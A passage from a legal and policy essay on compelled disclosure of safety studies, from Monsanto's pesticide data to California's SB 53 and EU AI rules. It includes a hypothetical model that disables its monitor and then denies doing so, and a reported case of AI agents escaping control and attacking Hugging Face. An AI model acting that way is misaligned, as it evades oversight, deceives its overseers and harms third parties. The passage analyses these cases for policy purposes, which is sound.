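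## Property rights and free speech as limits on disclosure

A company can also argue that a disclosure law is unconstitutional. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the First Amendment limits its power to make people speak.

The property argument has three steps: a trade secret is property; publication destroys that property, because competitors can then use the information for free; and a government that publishes a company's secret has therefore carried out a taking and must pay for it. If this were always true, a law like section 14(b) of TSCA could cost the government a large sum whenever EPA released a valuable study. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the first two steps but held that the third follows only in some circumstances.

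### Monsanto's pesticide data

EPA must register a pesticide before anyone can sell it in the United States. Monsanto, a chemical company in Missouri, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to get its pesticides registered. Developing a pesticide typically took 14 to 22 years, and Monsanto marketed one of every 10,000 chemicals it tested, which was twice the average success rate.

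The 1972 pesticide law barred EPA from publishing trade secrets, and several courts decided that toxicity studies could qualify. Congress changed the law in 1978 to open most safety data to the public and let EPA use one company's data to assess a rival's product. Monsanto sued, and a federal trial judge blocked the new rules. The judge thought publication did the public little good because EPA's approval and the label already gave people the assurance they needed.

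Justice Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets are property. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. State law decides what counts as a trade secret for this purpose, and Missouri used the broad 1939 definition that the D.C. Circuit had rejected for FOIA requests a year earlier. EPA conceded that much of Monsanto's data met Missouri's definition. A safety study can therefore be a trade secret under the Fifth Amendment even if it isn't one under FOIA.

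Blackmun also accepted that publication destroys a trade secret. Monsanto could still use published data to develop new products, but it would lose the advantage of being the only company that had them. But he added in a footnote that if the data reveal harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product, the lost profit "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret", because it doesn't come from a competitor's use of the information. Suppose EPA publishes the rat study by Larkfield, the invented solvent maker, and Larkfield loses $8 million because garages don't want a solvent that causes tumours. It loses another $2 million because a rival uses the data to improve its own solvent. Only the $2 million could support a claim, so companies get no protection for the lost sales that give them the strongest reason to hide a bad result.

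### Why the date of submission mattered

Courts usually consider three factors when deciding whether a regulation is a taking: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it upsets the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". Blackmun thought the owner's expectations decided this case. What Monsanto could expect depended on the law when it submitted each study.

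| Date of submission | Law at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Protected formulas but did not mention safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Barred EPA from disclosing trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and the 1972 law protected them |
| From October 1, 1978 | Opened most safety data to the public | No |

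After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted data in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide in the United States. It could have refused them and sold the pesticide only abroad. Blackmun held that such an exchange is not a taking as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

For the years before 1972, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. Blackmun replied that the Act did not guarantee secrecy, because Congress could always authorise disclosure later, and a company in an industry that had long worried the public should have known that it might. Only the 1972 law contained an explicit promise to companies that submitted pesticide data.

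That promise was less clear than Blackmun suggested. By 1976 EPA was telling companies that the 1972 law did not protect their safety data, and some court rulings against the agency came only in 1978. A company that submitted a toxicity study in 1977 was therefore relying on a promise whose meaning was disputed.

Justice O'Connor agreed with most of the opinion but thought that publishing the data from before 1972 would also be a taking. The government had not customarily published such data, and the Trade Secrets Act forbade officials to do so. She pointed out that this Act carried substantial criminal penalties, while the 1972 law punished disclosure only if the official intended to defraud. She found it odd that a company "well served by lawyers" could rely on a promise of secrecy only if it appeared in the same part of the U.S. Code as the pesticide rules. Her objection is difficult to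 answer because Congress could repeal the 1972 promise as easily as it could authorise an exception to the Trade Secrets Act, so it isn't obvious why only the 1972 law created a reasonable expectation of secrecy.

Monsanto could not stop EPA from publishing even the data from 1972 to 1978. Blackmun wrote that Congress decides how much disclosure the public needs. He also wrote that disclosure lets people check EPA's decisions and judge risks particular to their own use of a pesticide. The trial judge should not have blocked the law, because Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation afterwards. A valid property claim may therefore require the federal government to pay for publishing a study without preventing publication.

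### Reading a study and relying on it

The 1978 pesticide rules, which are still largely in force, separate the right to read a company's data from the right to use them to register a product. The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* requires the aims, methods, results and significance of any test on a registered pesticide to be available to the public. The exceptions are manufacturing and quality control processes, the identity and proportions of inert ingredients, and methods for detecting those ingredients. EPA can disclose even this information if necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

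A rival can't use disclosed safety data to register its own product, at least for some years. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* gives the company that first registers a new active ingredient ten years of exclusive use of its data from the date of registration. A rival that relies on data submitted within the past fifteen years must also offer compensation.

Suppose Larkfield invents a weedkiller, submits its studies on March 1, 2010, and obtains registration on March 1, 2012.

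| Date of the rival's application | Can the rival rely on Larkfield's studies? |
|---|---|
| Before March 2022 | Only with Larkfield's permission |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | Yes, if it offers to pay |
| From March 2025 | Yes, for free |

In June 2023 an invented rival, Brookmere, applies to sell a copy of the weedkiller and offers Larkfield $1 million to use its studies. Larkfield wants $4 million. If they still disagree after ninety days, either company can demand binding arbitration, and they share the cost. The arbitrator sets the price at $2.2 million. EPA can register Brookmere's product before the arbitrator decides. If Brookmere refuses to take part in the arbitration, EPA cancels the registration, and if Larkfield refuses, it loses its right to payment.

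The period of paid use lasts only three years in this example, because the fifteen years start when Larkfield submits the data and the ten years start when EPA registers the product. If EPA had taken five years to register the weedkiller, there would have been no period of paid use. Larkfield could get up to three more years of exclusive use by registering the product for minor uses that meet certain conditions.

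The price is hard to predict because the law gives arbitrators no formula for setting it. The trial judge in *Monsanto* objected to the lack of a formula and to the rule that courts could review an award only for fraud or other misconduct. The Supreme Court put off the question because no arbitration had taken place yet. In 1985 it held that Congress could limit judges' role in this way, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agric. Prods. Co* (1985).

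This system protects much of a study's commercial value without keeping the results secret. From 2012, the public can read about the weedkiller, while Larkfield still has ten years in which no rival can use the data for registration. But the system depends on rivals needing EPA's permission to sell. If Brookmere could sell its copy without registration, EPA would have no way to make Brookmere pay.

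The protection also does not apply abroad, so a foreign regulator might accept a copy of Larkfield's study from someone else. The law therefore forbids EPA to knowingly give the data to anyone acting for a company that makes or sells pesticides abroad, unless the owner consents. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they are not seeking them for such a company and will not negligently let one obtain them. A false affirmation can be a crime. EPA also records each reader's name and gives it to the owner.

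These conditions make the data much less public than the studies that EFSA posts online. A toxicologist could read Larkfield's study and criticise it, but posting the whole report online might break the affirmation. In public proceedings on whether a pesticide causes unreasonable harm, however, EPA can disclose relevant data to anyone.

### The cigarette ingredients case

Tobacco companies defeated a Massachusetts disclosure law in 2002. The law required them to give the state a list of the added ingredients in every brand of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco, by relative amount, as the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* explains. According to *Takings, trade secrets, and tobacco*, the lists would become public records if the health department found a "reasonable scientific basis" for thinking that publication could reduce health risks and the state's attorney general advised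 that it would not be an unconstitutional taking.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled that the law was an unconstitutional taking, but its judges split three ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004). Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, and Judge Lipez, who dissented, agreed on the test but reached opposite results. Judge Selya agreed with Torruella's result for different reasons. The decision is therefore a weaker precedent than one with a single majority opinion.

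Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarises the court's reasoning. The state's aim of protecting health may have been compelling, but the law was poorly designed to achieve it, and the speculative gains did not justify the enormous harm of losing trade secrets. Massachusetts also offered the companies no substantial benefit in return, and it could not make them give up their secrets just to sell a legal product.

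The Massachusetts case differs from *Monsanto* most clearly in the kind of information involved. The companies challenged the part of the law that concerned their products' composition. A list of ingredients and their relative amounts helps a competitor copy a cigarette but doesn't show whether any ingredient harms smokers. A toxicity study describes a product's effects and usually contains much less information about how to make it. TSCA and the pesticide law both protect some details of a product's composition while making the safety tests public.

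The companies also had stronger expectations than Monsanto did after 1978. The Massachusetts law went further than any earlier regulation of the tobacco industry, and the companies had developed many of their recipes before the law existed.

The distinction between a benefit and a mere right to sell is less convincing, because Monsanto's registration was also permission to sell a legal product. But the Supreme Court gave it some support in 2015 in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a case about raisins. The Court described Monsanto's registration as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, which the government could grant in exchange for data. It held that selling raisins was not a special benefit of that kind, so the government could not demand part of a farmer's crop in return for allowing it. A disclosure law for a new product may therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge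 if the product is dangerous enough to need a licence and the company submits its studies to get one.

The remedy differed as well. The First Circuit stopped Massachusetts from publishing the lists, whereas Monsanto could only ask for money.

### xAI's property claim

California's AB 2013 is now a test of how these principles apply to AI. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. It does not require developers to publish safety studies, but a court ruling on it could affect laws that do.

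xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic also posted summaries. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, unlike SB 53, California's law on the safety practices of frontier developers.

xAI argues that the law is a "per se" taking, which means that California is simply appropriating its property, as if the state had built a road across the company's land. If a court agreed, it would not have to weigh the public's interest in the information. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won with this argument over a trade secret. He also doubts that a high-level summary would reveal one. For example, a developer might have a secret method of filtering web pages that makes its models much better at mathematics.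 It could report that it filters its data without explaining how.

xAI's alternative argument is that the law is a regulatory taking, under the same three factors that the Supreme Court considered in *Monsanto*. The company claims that it had no reason to expect such a law when it developed its methods, and that AB 2013 came to its attention only a year after it started operating. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was in its infancy then, so xAI could not reasonably assume that none would follow.

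*Monsanto* partly supports Hattingh's reply. Nobody had explicitly promised xAI secrecy, and the Court held that a general trade secrets statute did not amount to such a promise. But Blackmun also relied on the pesticide industry's long history of regulation, which generative AI did not have in 2023. And Monsanto had submitted its data to obtain a registration, while xAI had released its early models without asking California for anything. Hattingh acknowledges that the law's retroactive reach weakens the state's case, because a company can't decide not to release a model that is already out. Under Justice O'Connor's view, which lost in 1984, xAI would have a better claim.

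On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter competitively, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

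This ruling leaves the main property questions open. xAI could return with a detailed account of its secrets, which courts can keep confidential during a case. Still, having to be specific is an obstacle for companies that object to disclosure in general. PTC Therapeutics lost its European case over a trial report for a similar reason.

### When the government can compel speech

xAI also argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak. American courts use three tests for laws that require a company to publish information, and the choice of test often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them:

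| Test | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | It must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | It must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | It must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

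The boundaries between these tests have become less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies now argue that other factual disclosures are controversial too.

Bernal started from strict scrutiny, because AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. He then found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical data. Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he chose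 *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

The judge did not believe xAI's suggestion that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But he left open whether California was demanding more than it needed, and wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech. That was not enough to suspend the law, which required xAI to show that it would probably win. He also rejected, for now, its argument that the law was too vague, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

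The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. Although the Knight Institute usually defends free speech against government restrictions, it supports California in this case. Its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026), argues for a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because AB 2013's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive.

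### Facts and opinions in safety research

The Ninth Circuit's earlier cases suggest that a law is more likely to survive a free speech challenge if it requires companies to publish facts than if it makes them express opinions. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested the state could require the companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. The court also blocked a law that made online businesses report the risks their services posed to children, because it required them to give opinions about what was harmful.

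Health warnings have had mixed results in court. In 2019 the court upheld a city law requiring shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings for glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

A duty to publish a study avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a law required Larkfield to put "causes cancer" on every can of solvent. The company could object that, in its view, the rats' tumours arise through a mechanism that people don't have. If the law instead required Larkfield to publish the methods and the results for each rat, the company would not have to endorse any view about whether the solvent causes cancer in people, and it could publish its own explanation beside the data.

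A duty to write a new risk assessment is harder to defend than a duty to disclose a finished study, because the company has to decide what counts as a serious risk and how likely it is. A finished study also contains opinions, usually in its discussion section, but the company has already written them. The Ninth Circuit's remark about existing policies suggests that judges may consider this difference important, although none of these cases concerned a duty to publish a company's complete research.

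Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful than about those that explain how it works, though they stress that this is not a formal rule. If they are right, a law that required only unfavourable findings would be risky. FDAAA 801 is a safer model because it requires the same tables from every covered trial, whether or not the drug worked.

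The connection to a sale may be harder to establish. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products on the market. That reasoning applies easily to a study of a solvent that garages can buy, but poorly to a study of a product that the company hasn't released and may never release. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny to a law that forced the company to publish such a study.

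A legislature could reduce the risk by having companies submit their studies to an agency, which would then publish them, as EPA does with chemical studies. Bernal distinguished a duty to report to the government from AB 2013's duty to address the public directly. But submitting reports to an agency would not protect a law that requires companies to state opinions. The social media companies had to send their reports to California's attorney general, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny.

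## What AI laws and bills require developers to disclose

As of December 2026, California requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and summaries of some tests, and to report certain accidents to officials. The European Union's rules also cover plans, tests and accidents, but developers report mainly to a regulator and publish shortened versions of their plans and test reports only in some cases. New York will impose duties similar to California's from January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

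The table sorts the disclosure duties in California, New York and the EU. None requires a developer to publish a complete safety study. The EU's rules come closest, because they let a regulator demand detailed test results in confidence.

| Law | What the developer discloses | Type | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Plan | Public |
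| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments of a newly released model | Summary | Public |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments of risk from the company's own use of its models | Summary | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework and risk assessments | Plan and summary | Public |
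| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Assessments of internal use; safety incidents | Summary and incident report | State officials |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework and a report on each model | Plan and detailed report | AI Office; shortened versions for the public in some cases |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Incident report | AI Office |
| EU AI Act | Test methods and results | Closest to an underlying study | AI Office, on request |

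### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, and protects the model from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

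A summary can leave out much, including the underlying data that TSCA counts as part of a study. Under SB 53, a developer that tried a thousand times to get a model to help design a pathogen could perhaps report only that the risk stayed below its threshold.

The duty also covers only assessments a company conducts under its own framework. Suppose Fernhill, an invented frontier developer, tests a new model's knowledge of biology because its framework says it will. In a separate experiment designed to provoke deception, its researchers find that the model switches off the monitoring of its actions in one run out of twenty. Fernhill's public report has to summarise the biology tests but doesn't have to mention the experiment. Fernhill doesn't have to report the result as an incident either, because SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. However, it would risk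 a penalty if it announced that it had no evidence of such behaviour, since the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A study showing that a chatbot worsened depression in teenagers would fall outside the law, as would the research on AI's economic harm that OpenAI was reportedly reluctant to publish. The Legislature found that public trust would benefit from more access to information as companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts", but it required only summaries, and only about catastrophic risks.

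The public gets even less information about models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. The developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

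SB 53 exempts these summaries and incident reports from California's public records law, whereas section 14(b) of TSCA opens most chemical safety studies to public records requests. From January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the details aggregated and the companies' names removed.

An employee could still report Fernhill's experiment to the state. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That provision doesn't protect them if they give the study to a newspaper.

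### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act changed considerably after Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. That version required developers to document and retain detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). This requirement would have preserved the evidence behind a summary, even though the public couldn't see it. Hochul had already agreed with legislators to amend the law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. They brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

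Under the amended Act, large developers will publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and, every three months, send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of internal use, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within the department will be able to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office could therefore make the New York law more demanding than California's without new legislation.

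The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for companies that have used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU. A Code of Practice explains one way to meet these duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies by other means.

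Signatories give their frameworks, and a report on each model they put on the European market, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In each report, the company explains how it analysed and tested for each severe risk, and includes outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements allow. The public sees shortened versions of these documents, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

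The AI Office can also demand technical documents under the Act itself, including a detailed account of a company's evaluation methods and results. If the company gives a false or incomplete answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026. An official who suspected that Fernhill had found something troubling could therefore ask for the results, but would have to keep any trade secrets confidential.

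European incident reports also contain more than Californian ones. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code gives companies two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, and requires a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies have to analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and explain what they have done to fix the problem, so a good report would be a small safety study.

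The EU AI Act may not cover studies of unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could argue that studies of such a model fall outside the AI Office's authority, even if it is the developer's most dangerous model.

### Who checks a redaction

Unlike the training-data law that xAI is challenging, SB 53 lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

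SB 53 does not name anyone to review these redactions or require an official to approve them. Developers do not have to send the state the full version or show that disclosure would harm them, as chemical companies often must under TSCA.

SB 53 does not set a specific penalty for a false redaction. The attorney general could argue that a document with unjustified redactions does not comply with the law, or that a dishonest justification is a misleading statement about how the company manages risk. Either violation could cost a large developer up to $1 million. But only the attorney general can sue, and the law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general would also have to use general investigative powers to get the hidden text, because SB 53 gives the office no routine access to it.

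New York's amended Act also permits redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Davis Polk. In Europe, signatories can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, but the AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The AI Office can therefore compare the two versions. However, the large fines for misleading the Commission apply to what companies tell it on request, and don't expressly cover excessive deletions from a public summary.

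### Can the exceptions empty the law?

Before SB 53 became law, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) argued that it and bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois all resolved any conflict between safety and trade secrecy in favour of secrecy. Almost anything valuable that a developer keeps to itself can be a trade secret, including the knowledge that a method does not work. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability might qualify.

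Hattingh gives the example of a developer that invents a highly efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully, but readers would then have no way to judge the result. Hattingh also expects companies to redact information that may not qualify as a trade secret, since courts usually decide that only after someone sues. The many weak secrecy claims in EPA's chemical files support this prediction.

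Hattingh's longer-term worry is about property rights. He fears that an unqualified exception for trade secrets could give AI companies a reasonable expectation of secrecy, as the 1972 pesticide law did for Monsanto. The danger seems real for documents that companies write while the exception is in force, but much smaller for a later law about new models.

There are good reasons to allow some redactions. A full account of how testers got a model to give useful advice on a pathogen could help someone repeat it, and a description of a weakness in a company's defences could help a thief steal the model. The Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports confidential, and Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets that the law should protect. But these are mostly reasons to keep information from the public and competitors, and they are much weaker when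 applied to a regulator with secure computers and a duty of confidentiality.

Trade secrecy may also be a smaller problem than omission. Readers can see a redaction, and the developer has to give some reason for it. When Fernhill leaves its deception experiment out of a summary, readers get no explanation and can't tell that anything is missing. Even a perfect review of redactions would not catch the omission, because SB 53 never required Fernhill to include the experiment.

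### The first year of SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts a model card or system card (the technical document that developers often publish with a new model) as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Several companies were already publishing these documents and safety frameworks, so their existence is weak evidence that the law produced new information. The law did make voluntary promises enforceable. Nobody appears to have counted the redactions in these documents, and SB 53 assigns no agency to do so.

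In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a violation, accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The episode shows one benefit of publishing safety plans, which is that outsiders can point out when a company may have broken its own.

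A much more serious test came in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

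Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Damage to computers alone would have to exceed $1 billion, the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Before signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks the veto was a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

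The state had to use other powers to find out more. It opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in mid-November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

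The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims, and CyberScoop had asked OpenAI for a response but had not received one when it published *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If the figure is right, the public learned it from a lawsuit because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to include any of these cases in a public report, and perhaps required it to report few of them to the state.

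In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, that California would have to rely on media stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law, rather than on the reports it requires. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to answer opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The expert report that preceded the law had recommended strong independent checks of companies' safety claims (Bommasani and colleagues). SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any.

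### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by December 4, 2026. Three major proposals were before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Beyond that, they differ:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards.
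- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The three proposals deal more with testing and release than with publication, but they could bring companies' internal research to the government's attention. A regulator that approves models could demand a company's own studies with each application, as EPA does for pesticides. Evaluators who work inside a company could ask about experiments that never appeared in a report. The public would benefit only indirectly unless the final law required the regulator to publish what it received.

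The two leading developers have also made proposals. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require companies to publish frameworks and reports with "appropriate redactions to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that these categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Each company would write its own framework and report and choose the redactions. OpenAI also proposes an annual audit, which would check whether the company followed its framework but not whether its report was complete.

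Anthropic's bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that the bill would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Overriding state laws could reduce disclosure even if the federal law appeared stricter. Khan warns of this risk in OpenAI's plan, under which Congress could override state laws, including SB 53, years before the federal government had working methods for evaluating models.

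### Proposals that would reach the studies

Section 14(b) roughly makes chemical safety studies public because they are safety studies. No law in force in California or the EU does the same for internal AI safety studies. Existing proposals would close different parts of this gap.

Hattingh would bar developers from redacting a trade secret if disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Developers would send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing the company's side. Hattingh also points to a federal liability bill with a simpler rule, under which developers who wanted its legal protection could redact only secrets "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product". Both ideas would make published documents more informative, but neither would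 oblige Fernhill to disclose its deception experiment unless another provision required the document to include it.

Khan goes further and asks lawmakers to specify which fields a report must contain and in how much detail. Companies would confidentially file an unredacted version with a regulator, and someone other than the company would settle disputes over redactions. If the required fields included a list of every experiment on catastrophic risk, including those outside the framework, Fernhill could no longer omit its result without filing a false report.

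The first version of the RAISE Act suggests a way to preserve the evidence behind such a list. Developers would keep detailed records of their tests, and the regulator could ask for the records of any experiment that looked important. When companies redact text, SB 53 already requires them to keep the original for five years, so extending that duty to test records would be a fairly small change to the statute. The change would matter most for experiments whose results a company chose not to publish.

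## Which features could work for AI

Legislators who want AI companies to disclose their safety research could borrow several features from the laws on chemicals, medicines, food and vehicles. They would first have to decide which documents to cover. SB 53 leaves much of that decision to developers, so Fernhill, the invented frontier developer, could omit the experiment in which its model switched off monitoring of its actions.

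### Defining a safety study

TSCA defines a safety study by its subject, so a company can't exclude a study by leaving it out of a plan. An AI law could likewise cover any investigation of whether a model causes harm, helps people cause harm or evades human control, along with the underlying data. The duty to disclose could begin when the developer releases the model or starts using it for its own work.

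The definition should include tests of what a model can do, such as the length of the tasks it can finish alone, much as EPA's definition includes a chemical's boiling point. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used such measurements in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to help judge whether two Anthropic models could carry out sabotage.

The comparison with chemicals is weaker on what counts as one study. A two-year rat study is easy to identify because it has a plan, a laboratory and a final report. AI researchers may run dozens of small experiments in a week and write up only a few. A law that covered all of them would make the important results hard to find, while one that covered only finished reports would let companies avoid disclosure by not finishing any. A reasonable compromise might be to cover any result that a company writes up, or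 that anyone there relies on when deciding how to train, monitor or release a model.

### A report on deception

Suppose Fernhill does write up its experiment. Its researchers gave the model office tasks 400 times while a separate program monitored it. The model switched off the monitor in 20 runs, and in 14 of those it denied doing so when the researchers asked afterwards.

A rule modelled on section 14(b) would make the report public, except for information that reveals how Fernhill trains its models or the proportions of its training data. It would also need an exception that section 14(b) lacks, for details that would help someone cause serious harm or that would endanger national security.

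| Part of the report | Public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, number of runs and scoring method | Yes | They explain the test, not how to make the model |
| Outcome of each run | Yes | It is underlying information, like the record for each rat |
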